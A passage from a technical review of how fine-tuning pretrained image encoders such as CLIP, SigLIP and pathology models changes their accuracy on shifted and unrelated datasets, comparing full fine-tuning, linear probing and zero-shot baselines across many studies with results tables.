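The linear analysis predicts that full fine-tuning will do worse than linear probing when the pretrained encoder is good and the test images differ greatly from the training images. Kumar and colleagues tested this on real encoders with ten distribution shifts. Later benchmarks also included the pretrained model without any fine-tuning, which often does better than either full fine-tuning or linear probing.

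### Ten distribution shifts

The ten shifts start from six training sets. In Living-17, a model learns broad animal categories from some subtypes and is tested on other subtypes. For example, it learns "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and is tested on brown bears and polar bears. Entity-30 is built the same way, with categories such as fruit and insects. In DomainNet, the model trains on sketches and is tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of objects. In FMoW, it trains on satellite images of North America and is tested on images of Africa and Europe. The remaining shifts start from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

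For ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues used CLIP's ViT-B/16. For the other five training sets, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained either as part of CLIP or with MoCo, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Full fine-tuning began with a randomly initialized head. They tried six learning rates (three on ImageNet) and chose the rate and the stopping point by accuracy on held-out in-domain images.

On those in-domain images, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and linear probing 82.9%. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the shifted images.

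| Training images | Test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (collected the same way) | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 (collected the same way) | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) | 27.8 | 45.7 |
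| Entity-30 | other subtypes | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 | other subtypes | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 |

Linear probing was more accurate than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. Its average lead across all ten was 6.9 points, but this comes mostly from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where it led by 18 to 24 points. On the other seven, its average lead was only about 1.2 points. The overall average therefore overstates the accuracy lost to fine-tuning on mild shifts and understates it on severe ones.

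DomainNet is also unusual because full fine-tuning was less accurate than probing even on sketches (84.5% against 89.4%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of around 20,000 images may have been too small. Small training sets can't fully explain the losses elsewhere, since fine-tuning on more than a million ImageNet images still left accuracy on ImageNet-R 18 points below probing.

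On CIFAR-10.1, by contrast, full fine-tuning beat linear probing by 9.6 points, compared with 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 itself. CIFAR-10.1's creators copied the procedure used to build CIFAR-10 and described the resulting shift as minute. The same fine-tuned networks were less accurate than linear probing on STL, so the choice of test set alone can reverse the ranking.

As a control, Kumar and colleagues used accuracy on the shifted images to decide when to stop training, which raised accuracy by 2.0 points for full fine-tuning and 0.9 points for linear probing. Stopping at the wrong time therefore explains about one point of the gap between the two methods.

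### Comparison with zero-shot CLIP

Comparing two fine-tuning methods doesn't show whether either improves on the original model. CLIP can be used zero-shot, so its accuracy without fine-tuning can serve as a baseline. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) included this baseline in *Revisiting Mixout*, where they tested GMixout, a gentler training method that works like an ensemble of many partly updated networks. They trained CLIP's ViT-B/16 on one of DomainNet's four styles and tested it on the other three. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on sketches.

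| Method | Sketches | Photographs | Clip art | Paintings | Average of the three shifted styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 65.4 | 82.9 | 69.3 | 66.1 | 72.8 |
| Linear probing | 75.7 | 71.4 | 65.4 | 56.4 | 64.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 80.7 | 65.7 | 67.7 | 53.7 | 62.4 |

Full fine-tuning gained 15.3 points on sketches and lost 10.4 points on the other styles. Randomly altering the training images, such as by cropping them or changing their colours, barely helped. With these alterations, the shifted average was 63.0% for full fine-tuning and 65.0% for linear probing.

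Linear probing also scored 8.4 points below the untouched model, even though its encoder never changed. The head started as the zero-shot classifier, so training it on sketches caused the entire loss. The trained head probably came to rely on features that separate the classes in sketches, some of which don't separate them in photographs. Radford and colleagues found smaller losses of the same kind on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, also with a frozen CLIP encoder.

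Damage to the encoder therefore may not account for all ten points that full fine-tuning lost. Subtracting the head's share would not isolate the encoder's, because the head learns differently when the encoder is also changing.

Averaged over the four training styles, zero-shot CLIP scored 70.1% on the shifted images, linear probing 62.4% and full fine-tuning 61.5%. When the training images were paintings, full fine-tuning beat linear probing, 61.6% to 60.2%. Linear probing on sketches also lowered the shifted accuracy of a larger CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, from 79.2% to 73.3%.

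### The starting head

On DomainNet, probing beat fine-tuning by 24 points in Kumar and colleagues' results but by only 2 in Aminbeidokhti and colleagues'. The two studies used different encoders and different versions of the dataset, which makes it hard to tell why the gaps differ. Their ImageNet results are easier to compare because both used CLIP's ViT-B/16 and the same four shifted collections. The table combines these results, in per cent. The random-head rows and the first linear-probe row come from Kumar and colleagues, and the rest come from Aminbeidokhti and colleagues.

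| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2 | 62.0 | 76.4 | 46.6 | 51.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, random head | 81.7 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 40.5 | 27.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, class-name head | 83.7 | 73.9 | 65.0 | 47.1 | 40.0 |
| Linear probing, first study | 79.7 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| Linear probing, second study | 77.0 | 66.4 | 70.0 | 43.7 | 45.7 |

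Linear probing scores differ by no more than about three points between the studies. Full fine-tuning scores differ far more, and were about 12 points higher on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A when the head was initialized from the class names. With that head, full fine-tuning and linear probing both average 56.5% over the four shifted collections, whereas with a random head fine-tuning trailed by ten points. This is consistent with the theorem about misaligned heads, but the comparison isn't controlled, because batch sizes and other training settings also differed between the studies.

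Even with a better head, full fine-tuning was 11.4 points less accurate than the untouched model on ImageNet-R and 11.6 points less accurate on ImageNet-A. It gained 11.9 points on ImageNetV2 and was level on sketches. The average over the four collections was 56.5%, against 59.1% for zero-shot, because the gain on ImageNetV2 offset about half of the losses.

### Encoders with little to lose

Freezing the encoder is a bad choice when it was already weak on the new images. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also used iWildCam, which contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Its shifted test images differ in camera, background and lighting. The score is macro-F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms in each species and weights all species equally. On the shifted images, zero-shot CLIP scored 12.7, linear probing on the frozen encoder 24.7 and full fine-tuning 36.4.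 On in-domain images, the scores were 11.5, 31.6 and 46.5, respectively.

The result was similar on CIFAR-100. After training on clean images, full fine-tuning reached 57.6% accuracy on versions with heavy noise, blur and other corruption, compared with 42.9% for linear probing and 33.3% for zero-shot CLIP.

The encoder's pretraining also matters. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much smaller collection than CLIP's, full fine-tuning on DomainNet's photographs scored 55.1% on the other styles, compared with 49.0% for linear probing. Fine-tuning also did better in Kumar and colleagues' test of a weaker encoder on Living-17. Linear probing seems to need embeddings that already separate the classes in both kinds of image, and CLIP's evidently don't do so for wildlife camera images.

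### Fewer images and longer training

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with fewer training images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the shifted score is the average over the same four collections. Zero-shot CLIP scores 68.2% on ImageNet and 59.1% on the shifted images.

| Images per class | Full fine-tuning, ImageNet | Full fine-tuning, shifted | Linear probing, ImageNet | Linear probing, shifted |
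|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72.7 | 48.1 | 72.0 | 56.7 |
| 50 | 74.7 | 47.7 | 73.3 | 56.2 |
| 100 | 76.9 | 48.8 | 74.7 | 55.9 |
| 200 | 78.7 | 49.3 | 75.8 | 56.2 |
| All | 83.7 | 56.5 | 77.0 | 56.5 |

The amount of training data affects accuracy on the shifted collections under full fine-tuning, but hardly at all under linear probing. With 25 images per class, full fine-tuning gained 4.5 points on ImageNet over the zero-shot model but lost 11.0 on the shifted collections. It is a poor choice for someone with a small labelled set, since linear probing comes within a point of its ImageNet accuracy.

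There is less evidence on longer training. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues extended training on ImageNet from 10 epochs to 30 only for four methods that restrict how the weights change. Average accuracy on shifted images stayed at 59.9% for LoRA, which limits each update to a low-rank matrix. It fell by 0.6 points for both GMixout and a method that updates a fixed random tenth of the weights, and by 3.6 points for Mixout, GMixout's predecessor. None of the four gained more than 0.3 points on ImageNet. Unrestricted fine-tuning could behave differently. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and colleagues where in-domain accuracy kept rising during fine-tuning while accuracy on shifted images levelled off.

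*LiDAR-Anchored Collaborative Distillation for Robust 2D Representations* (2026) found clearer harm with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. It continued DINOv2's own label-free training on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, for 1 epoch and for 25. The longer run improved results on in-domain data but worsened them on out-of-domain datasets. The further training had no classification head that could become misaligned, so the extra epochs must have made the encoder itself worse on those datasets.

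### Larger pretraining sets and larger losses

If broad pretraining makes an encoder robust, one would expect the most broadly pretrained encoders to stay robust after fine-tuning. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite with a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB. It uses eight collections that share ImageNet's classes: the four shifted ones above, ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings), cartoon and drawing versions of ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-C (photographs with added corruption). A model fine-tunes on one collection and then takes a test on the other seven. For fine-tuning on collection i, the score is

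$$RI_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

where n is 8, A_i^(j) is the accuracy on collection j after fine-tuning and A_pre^(j) is the accuracy before. Repeating this for all eight collections and averaging gives one number per encoder, and a negative number means that fine-tuning lowered accuracy elsewhere.

In the main comparison, every encoder was trained on ImageNet after pretraining, so that all shared the same 1,000 outputs, and then fine-tuned for ten epochs. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for ViT-B/16 encoders. AugReg is a standard recipe of image alterations and regularisation.

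| Pretraining data | Approximate number of images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with AugReg | 1.3 million | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-21k, with AugReg | 14 million | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | −38.0 | −2.0 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | −38.1 | −2.0 |

The LAION-2B encoder's average accuracy on the eight collections fell from roughly 60% to below 25% after fine-tuning. The accuracy of the encoder pretrained on ImageNet alone rose slightly from about 42%, leaving it far more accurate than the LAION-2B encoder. Linear probing kept almost all of the larger encoders' accuracy, though it tended to do worse on the collection used for training.

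Hwang and colleagues considered several explanations, including that a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. But the ImageNet-21k encoder with AugReg started only a few points behind the CLIP encoders and lost 5.5 points, while those lost 38.

CLIP's training on image-text pairs could also have caused the collapse. To test this, they fine-tuned ViT-B/32 CLIP models pretrained on 100 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images, with class-name embeddings as the head and no ImageNet training beforehand. The models started at 38.6%, 42.6% and 48.7% accuracy and lost 7.3, 23.8 and 33.0 points, respectively. Fine-tuning reversed their order, and since all three trained on image-text pairs, that method alone can't explain the collapse.

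Their evidence from smaller ResNet-50 CLIP models is weaker. One pretrained on 15 million images lost only 2.6 points, compared with 24.1 for OpenAI's, but it started with much lower accuracy, and both ended at 12.7%.

Hwang and colleagues thought overfitting was unlikely to explain the collapse, because the CLIP encoders collapsed early in training even though they learned the fine-tuning data more slowly than the ImageNet-21k encoder. A much smaller learning rate did not prevent the collapse. Choosing the best checkpoint on held-out images from the fine-tuning collection did not prevent it either, and the LAION-2B encoder still lost an average of 40.4 points.

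The researchers also fine-tuned on ImageNet's validation set, which contains 50 ordinary photographs per class, because drawings and cartoons might be unusually harmful training data. OpenAI's encoder still lost 31.0 points on ImageNet-R and 33.4 on ImageNet-A, while the encoder pretrained on ImageNet alone gained 2.9 and 8.3.

Hwang and colleagues call the size of the fine-tuning set a major determinant of how much accuracy a model loses. When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on small subsets of ImageNet's training images, accuracy fell both on ImageNet and on the shifted collections, and it recovered as the subsets grew. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' results with 25 to 200 images per class are consistent with this, but their losses are much smaller. With 50 images per class, their CLIP model lost 11.4 points on average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, while Hwang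 and colleagues' OpenAI encoder lost about 28. Both models began near 60%. The training recipe therefore also seems to matter a great deal, although Hwang and colleagues' model had already been through a round of ImageNet training. Why large-scale pretraining makes an encoder more fragile remains unexplained.

### Newer encoders

The losses persist in at least one newer family of encoders. Hwang and colleagues ran ImageNet-RIB on Google's image-text encoders SigLIP and SigLIP 2, the latter from 2025. With class-name heads, average accuracy fell from 60.6% to 39.3% for SigLIP and from 59.3% to 33.6% for SigLIP 2. A CLIP encoder of the same size, pretrained on LAION-2B, fell from 53.5% to 16.1%. The newer encoders kept roughly twice as much accuracy as CLIP, but SigLIP 2 lost more than SigLIP.

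*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) trained DINOv3 to find the manipulated regions of doctored photographs and tested it on other collections of doctored photographs. Low-rank updates beat full fine-tuning at every encoder size. With a large and varied training set, the gap was small, at 2.1 points of F1 for the largest encoder, but full fine-tuning collapsed when training data were scarce. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the specific editing traces in the training images. Both methods update the encoder, so the comparison shows that the amount of change matters for DINOv3 but does not show that freezing the encoder would be better.

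SigLIP 2 can also gain from further training. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) continued training a large SigLIP 2 encoder without class labels and tested it with a probe on iWildCam. F1 on the shifted images rose from 11.3 for the frozen encoder to 16.9, and to 21.4 when the training also used metadata recorded with the images. SigLIP 2 improved on all four of the paper's datasets, by amounts similar to those for DINOv3. CLIP also started low on iWildCam and gained from full fine-tuning, and with a starting F1 of 11.3, SigLIP 2 had little performance to lose there.

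## Accuracy on unrelated datasets and tasks after fine-tuning

Distribution-shift benchmarks don't test whether an encoder fine-tuned to match products can still recognise food or match photographs with captions. Most studies that test fine-tuned encoders on other tasks find that performance drops, but a study of pathology encoders found that it improved in almost every test.

### SigLIP fine-tuned for image search

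Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied image retrieval in *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*. A retrieval system receives an image and compares embeddings to find others of the same class. Retrieval needs no head, so it tests the embedding space directly. The researchers fine-tuned SigLIP's ViT-Base image encoder on one of five collections, using a classification head that they discarded after training. The test classes did not appear in training.

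They tested each fine-tuned encoder on the other four collections and on ImageNet. They also tested whether it could still match photographs with captions, using SigLIP's original text encoder. The table gives the percentage-point change from the pretrained encoder. The image scores measure how well the top 20 results match the query's class, and the caption scores give the share of queries whose first result is correct. The last three columns are for the group's own training recipe.

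| Fine-tuned on | Same collection | Other images | Captions | Same collection, recipe | Other images, recipe | Captions, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | +5.5 | +0.3 | −3.0 | +6.6 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Clothing | +33.5 | −0.1 | −6.9 | +33.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Online products | +31.0 | −6.0 | −12.8 | +29.9 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Plants and animals | +14.8 | −1.6 | −16.4 | +14.9 | −0.5 | −2.4 |
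| Food | +20.4 | −7.7 | −12.8 | +22.3 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on products raised the product score from 45.9 to 76.9. The average score on other images fell from 50.9 to 44.9, and the caption-matching score fell from 68.5 to 55.7. The size of the gain did not predict the size of the loss, since fine-tuning on clothing brought a similar gain but left the scores on other images almost unchanged.

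Caption matching got worse in all five cases. The text encoder was not used in training, so nothing kept the image embeddings close to their captions. After training on plants and animals, the encoder lost 16.4 points on captions but only 1.6 on other images. Most of the caption loss is therefore probably due to misalignment between the two encoders, the problem Mukhoti and colleagues describe, and the image embeddings kept most of their ability to separate classes. Ypsilantis and colleagues saw larger losses with TIPS, another image-text encoder, which lost 35.6 points on captions and 4.8 on other images after the same training.

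Their recipe adds two penalties to the classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_{\text{emb}}\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\lVert f(x_j)-f_0(x_j)\rVert^2 + \lambda_\theta\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

Here f₀ is the untouched encoder, f is the encoder in training, θ₀ and θ are their weights, B is the number of images in a batch and N is the number of weights. The first penalty keeps the embeddings of ImageNet photographs near their original positions, and the second keeps the weights near their original values. The group tried a grid of 16 combinations of the two λ values and chose the one with the best average score on the new collection and held-out ImageNet images. The best values differed between collections and encoders, so a new user would have to repeat the search.

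On products, nearly all the benefit came from the embedding penalty. Used alone, it kept a gain of 30.0 points and limited the losses to 0.2 points on other images and 1.8 on captions. With the weight penalty alone, those losses were 3.0 and 7.6 points. When Ypsilantis and colleagues applied the embedding penalty to the product images instead of ImageNet, the gain on products shrank to 23.6 points, because training then pushed the same embeddings both to change and to stay the same.

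The penalty and the validation set both use ImageNet images, and ImageNet is also one of the five collections in the "other images" average, so that average somewhat overstates the recipe's benefit. The caption tests use COCO and Flickr30k instead, so the recovery there is better evidence that the recipe works. The recipe was less effective on TIPS. After training on plants and animals, TIPS still lost 4.8 points on captions, and it gained two points less on the plant and animal images than with ordinary fine-tuning.

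### CLIP fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on six others

Fine-tuning on very small training sets can also cause large drops in accuracy on other datasets. Wang, Gu and Huang (*VeFA*, 2026) fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on one of seven datasets, with 16 labelled images per class, and tested it on the other six. They compared low-rank updates (LoRA) with their own method, VeFA. The table gives percentage accuracy on the training dataset's test images and the average change in accuracy on the other six datasets, in percentage points.

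| Fine-tuned on | Zero-shot | LoRA | VeFA | Other six, LoRA | Other six, VeFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 93.2 | 96.3 | 96.4 | −2.4 | +0.2 |
| Food101 | 85.2 | 84.0 | 87.8 | −3.8 | −0.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 88.2 | 91.3 | 94.4 | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| Oxford Flowers | 67.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | −4.4 | +0.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 42.3 | 90.2 | 91.3 | −14.1 | −2.3 |
| DTD (textures) | 44.3 | 71.8 | 72.5 | −3.0 | +2.0 |
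| UCF101 (human actions) | 65.0 | 86.2 | 86.4 | −1.1 | +0.3 |

LoRA lowered accuracy on the other datasets in all seven cases, by 4.5 points on average. The largest drop came from EuroSAT, where training on 160 satellite photographs across ten classes lowered CLIP's accuracy on the other datasets by 14.1 points. Training on food photographs with LoRA even lowered accuracy on food. Wang and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 2, which restricts training, and did not run full fine-tuning on these image datasets.

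VeFA freezes every weight matrix W₀ and learns one scaling factor for each number that enters the layer:

$$W = W_0(I+\Lambda)$$

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of factors that start at zero. The layer's output is still W₀ multiplied by something, so it can't point in a direction that W₀ was unable to produce. LoRA has no such limit. Wang and colleagues call the new directions "intruder dimensions" and blame them for part of the forgetting. For a linear model, they show that the added error on the pretraining data splits into one part from new directions and another from changes within the old ones. VeFA makes the first part zero, and the size of its largest factor limits the second.

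This argument doesn't fully explain why VeFA does so little damage. Setting every factor to −1 would add no new direction, but it would make the layer output zero for every image. VeFA also has a quarter as many trainable weights as LoRA, so it may protect CLIP partly because it can change less. Wang and colleagues tested the intruder explanation by removing the new directions from LoRA updates that had harmed other tasks, which often recovered some but not all of the lost performance.

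### Training on long captions

CLIP learned from mostly short captions, and its text encoder reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some groups therefore fine-tune it on longer, more detailed descriptions. This makes it better at matching images with captions but usually lowers its zero-shot classification accuracy.

In *CLIP-FMoE*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP's ViT-L/14 on CC3M, about three million web images, with captions that a multimodal language model had rewritten. Their baseline updated only some layers of both encoders, about 65 million of the model's 428 million weights. Its average score for matching images with captions rose from 74.0 to 81.6, but its zero-shot accuracy over 11 datasets fell from 69.6% to 66.1%. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent and includes their own method.

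| Dataset | Untouched | Fine-tuned | CLIP-FMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 79.2 | 69.6 | 73.5 |
| Car models | 77.9 | 69.1 | 74.6 |
| Countries | 31.9 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| Aircraft models | 31.8 | 25.8 | 29.6 |
| Caltech101 | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| Pets | 93.2 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 72.9 | 74.9 |
| Food | 93.1 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 62.6 | 65.2 | 68.3 |
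| SUN397 (scenes) | 67.6 | 71.2 | 71.9 |

Accuracy fell most on tasks that require the exact name of a flower, car, country or aircraft, and rose on scenes and land use. One possible reason is that generated captions describe what is visible, such as "a red car parked by a wall", but rarely name the car's model, whereas web captions often do. Training on the generated captions would then make CLIP better at matching images to scene descriptions and worse at matching them to proper names, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

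CLIP-FMoE keeps the original layers and adds new ones beside them. A learned gate sets how much of each to use for every part of the input. This cut the average accuracy loss to 1.0 point and slightly improved caption matching, but the model needs about 50% more computation to process an image and its text.

In *ERCLIP*, Le, Tran and colleagues (2026) found larger ImageNet losses with far less data. They fine-tuned every weight of three sizes of CLIP in one pass through 20,000 COCO images. Each image had a short caption and a long description. They embedded each sentence of the description separately, then trained the image embedding to match both the average of those embeddings and the short caption's embedding. In a second version, a penalty kept the image and short-caption embeddings near those of a frozen copy of CLIP. The table gives ImageNet zero-shot accuracy and the average score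 on four tests of matching images with long captions, both in per cent.

| CLIP encoder | ImageNet, untouched | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ImageNet, with penalty | Long captions, untouched | Long captions, fine-tuned | Long captions, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.3 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 55.6 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.4 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 61.6 | 72.8 | 72.6 |

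The penalty recovered roughly a third of the accuracy lost on ImageNet and did not harm long-caption matching. Fine-tuning appears to do more damage on ImageNet than on some other tests. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning without the penalty lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy by 1.9 points but slightly raised that of the two larger encoders. Each result comes from a single run, and Le and colleagues treat versions that differ by less than about a point as tied.

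In an earlier version, Le and colleagues combined the sentences with an LSTM, a small recurrent network that started from random weights, instead of an average. ImageNet accuracy then fell by 12 to 14 points, and ViT-B/32 became worse even at long captions. Unlike an average of CLIP embeddings, which stays among the embeddings that CLIP already produces, an LSTM's output can lie anywhere. The result resembles Kumar and colleagues' finding about new heads, since in both cases the encoder adjusts to a randomly initialised component. Le and colleagues did not measure how far the embeddings moved, and the earlier version's settings were not fully matched.

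Le and colleagues also varied the number of training pairs for ViT-B/32 with the penalty in place. ImageNet accuracy was 63.5% after 1,000 pairs, 60.1% after 20,000 and 59.7% after 50,000. Hwang and colleagues found instead that fine-tuning on larger subsets of ImageNet did less damage. The two results are compatible. Le and colleagues always trained for one pass, so more pairs also meant more updates, and 1,000 pairs gave the encoder only about 16. Hwang and colleagues' larger subsets also covered more of the images they tested on.

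Both caption studies changed the text encoder as well as the image encoder, so some of the lost zero-shot accuracy may come from worse class-name embeddings. Fitting linear probes to the image embeddings before and after training would separate the two causes.

### Robot training

The largest drop in accuracy comes from robotics. Many robot controllers start from a vision-language model, which joins an image encoder to a language model and answers questions about pictures. Developers then fine-tune this model on recordings of robot movements, hoping its general knowledge will help the robot handle unfamiliar objects and instructions.

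*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL, a model with four billion weights, on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. The model scored 88.87% before robot training and 0.04% afterwards. Mixing general visual questions with the robot data in equal amounts did not prevent the drop.

Random guessing would score around half on yes-or-no questions, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers or gave the same one every time. Either could happen while the image encoder still represented the objects. Robot training changed the whole vision-language model, including the language model that writes the answers, so the drop is weak evidence of forgetting in the image encoder.

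Yu and colleagues then built a controller from two copies of the vision-language model. One copy stays frozen, while the other trains on robot data and can use the frozen copy's internal activations at every layer. They compared this design with a single trained copy and with two trained copies. The table gives the percentage success rate on four simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, in environments absent from training.

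| Design | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| One trained copy | 52.5 | 55.2 |
| Two trained copies | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| One trained and one frozen copy | 58.4 | 64.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the models are the same size. Freezing one copy added 9.4 points for the smaller model and 5.7 for the larger. With 480 trials per model, each gain has a standard error of about three points from chance alone, so the 9.4-point gain is fairly solid and the 5.7-point gain is less certain. Results might also vary by more than this between training runs.

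These results suggest that intact general knowledge helps a robot, but they don't show that it is necessary. The single trained copy of Qwen3-VL still succeeded in 55.2% of trials, even though the same kind of training had destroyed its POPE score. The frozen copy also contains a language model, so its benefit may not come from the image encoder. An experiment to isolate the encoder's effect would compare training the whole controller with training everything except the image encoder, and report the robot's success rate and a separate test of the embeddings for both.

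### Pathology encoders that improved

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that further training helped almost everywhere. They worked with ten encoders, from their own and other groups, that had been pretrained on microscope images of stained tissue. Hospitals use different stains and scanners, so the same tissue can look different and be mapped to different parts of the embedding space. A classifier trained on one hospital's slides may then fail on another's.

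Filiot and colleagues describe their training objective only in general terms, without giving the loss function. The training uses no labels and makes the encoder insensitive to the scanner and the stain. With such an objective, images of the same tissue should receive similar embeddings whichever scanner produced them, and images of different tissue should receive different ones.

They applied the same procedure to all ten encoders, then froze them and ran four sets of tests. The robustness index measures whether an image's neighbours in the embedding space share its biology, such as its tissue or cancer type, more than its hospital. The other three sets test prediction of gene activity from tissue images, tasks on whole slides (such as finding mutations or predicting survival) and tasks on small image tiles. The tile tasks produce a sum of ranks, where lower is better.

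| Test | Average before | Average after | Encoders that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness index | 0.72 | 0.87 | 10 of 10 |
| Gene activity (correlation) | 0.398 | 0.411 | 9 of 10 |
| Whole slides (average score) | 54.9 | 56.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Image tiles (sum of ranks) | 62 | 49 | 8 of 10 |

Every encoder became more robust and ranked higher overall across the other three sets of tests. The encoders that started out least robust generally gained most. Phikon-v2, for example, rose from 0.47 to 0.81 on the robustness index.

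Filiot and colleagues also examined how Phikon-v2 arranges lymph node images from five Dutch medical centres, none of which had contributed to the fine-tuning. They clustered the embeddings and measured how well the clusters matched the medical centre and the presence of cancer, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 a perfect match. Fine-tuning reduced agreement with the medical centre from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised agreement with the presence of cancer from 0.00 to 0.67.

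The results probably differ from those of the other studies because of what the training removed. Training on product labels does nothing to preserve differences that matter for food. Training for insensitivity to scanners removes a difference that is irrelevant to all the pathology tests and can cause a classifier to mistake a hospital's colour tint for a sign of disease. Filiot and colleagues similarly suggest that the scanner and stain act as structured noise, and that removing them makes the biology easier to separate. Training without labels can't be the whole reason, because label-free training on driving scenes made DINOv2 worse on other datasets.

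The tests were also much closer to the training data. They all used tissue images, so they show that the encoders improved across hospitals and tasks within pathology, but not what happened to their abilities outside it, which the CLIP and SigLIP studies did test.

Some of the gains on image tiles were on measures other than recognition. UNI2-h, the best encoder on these tests, improved its sum of ranks from 26 to 20 because its confidence estimates became more accurate and it became more robust to deliberately altered images. Its linear-probe accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.5%. That accuracy also fell for three other encoders, by at most 1.1 points, and rose for the remaining six. The whole-slide and gene-activity results don't depend on these small losses.

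## Measurements of the embedding space before and after training

Most of the evidence so far is a drop in accuracy, which can have causes other than damage to the encoder. A more direct test is to compare the embeddings of the same images before and after training. Training always moves the embeddings, but in some experiments they separate classes left out of training better afterwards.

### What each measure can detect

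| Measure | Method | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | Embed an image with the original and the trained encoder and measure the distance between the results | How much changed, harmful or not |
| Nearest-class-average accuracy | Average the embeddings of each class's labelled images and assign each test image to the nearest average | Whether distances still group images by class |
| Accuracy after refitting the head | Train a new linear head on each encoder's frozen embeddings | Whether a linear head can still separate the classes, even if distances are distorted |
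| Layer swapping | Copy layers from the trained encoder into the original and track accuracy | Where in the network the loss arises |

The distance embeddings move during fine-tuning is the hardest measurement to interpret. Shuffling the numbers in every embedding in the same way would move the embeddings a long way without losing any information. A tiny movement can make two aircraft models hard to tell apart if their embeddings were already close together.

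### How far embeddings move

Kumar and colleagues measured how far the embeddings of held-out images moved during full fine-tuning with a randomly initialized head. On Living-17, where the shifted images show new subtypes of the same animal categories, the average distance was 0.0188 for in-domain images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference is much larger than the margin of error of 0.0001 and is in the direction their theory predicts. But in-domain images moved only about 13% further, whereas in their linear model an image wholly outside the span of the training images doesn't move at all.

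The mismatch has at least two possible explanations. Brown bears look a lot like the black bears in the training set, so a brown bear's image may lie largely inside the span. Tomihari and Sato's analysis of nonlinear networks also predicts some movement for unfamiliar images. An average distance can't show which of these matters more.

The results on other datasets are mixed. The table gives average distances multiplied by 100. The "probe first" columns are for encoders whose head was a fully trained linear probe before fine-tuning began. The last column shows by how many percentage points ordinary fine-tuning trailed linear probing on the shifted images.

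| Training data | In-domain | Shifted | In-domain, probe first | Shifted, probe first | Accuracy deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 2.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Living-17 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 4.4 |
| DomainNet sketches | 207.6 | 160.0 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 24.2 |
| FMoW, North America | 4.87 | 5.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 4.6 |

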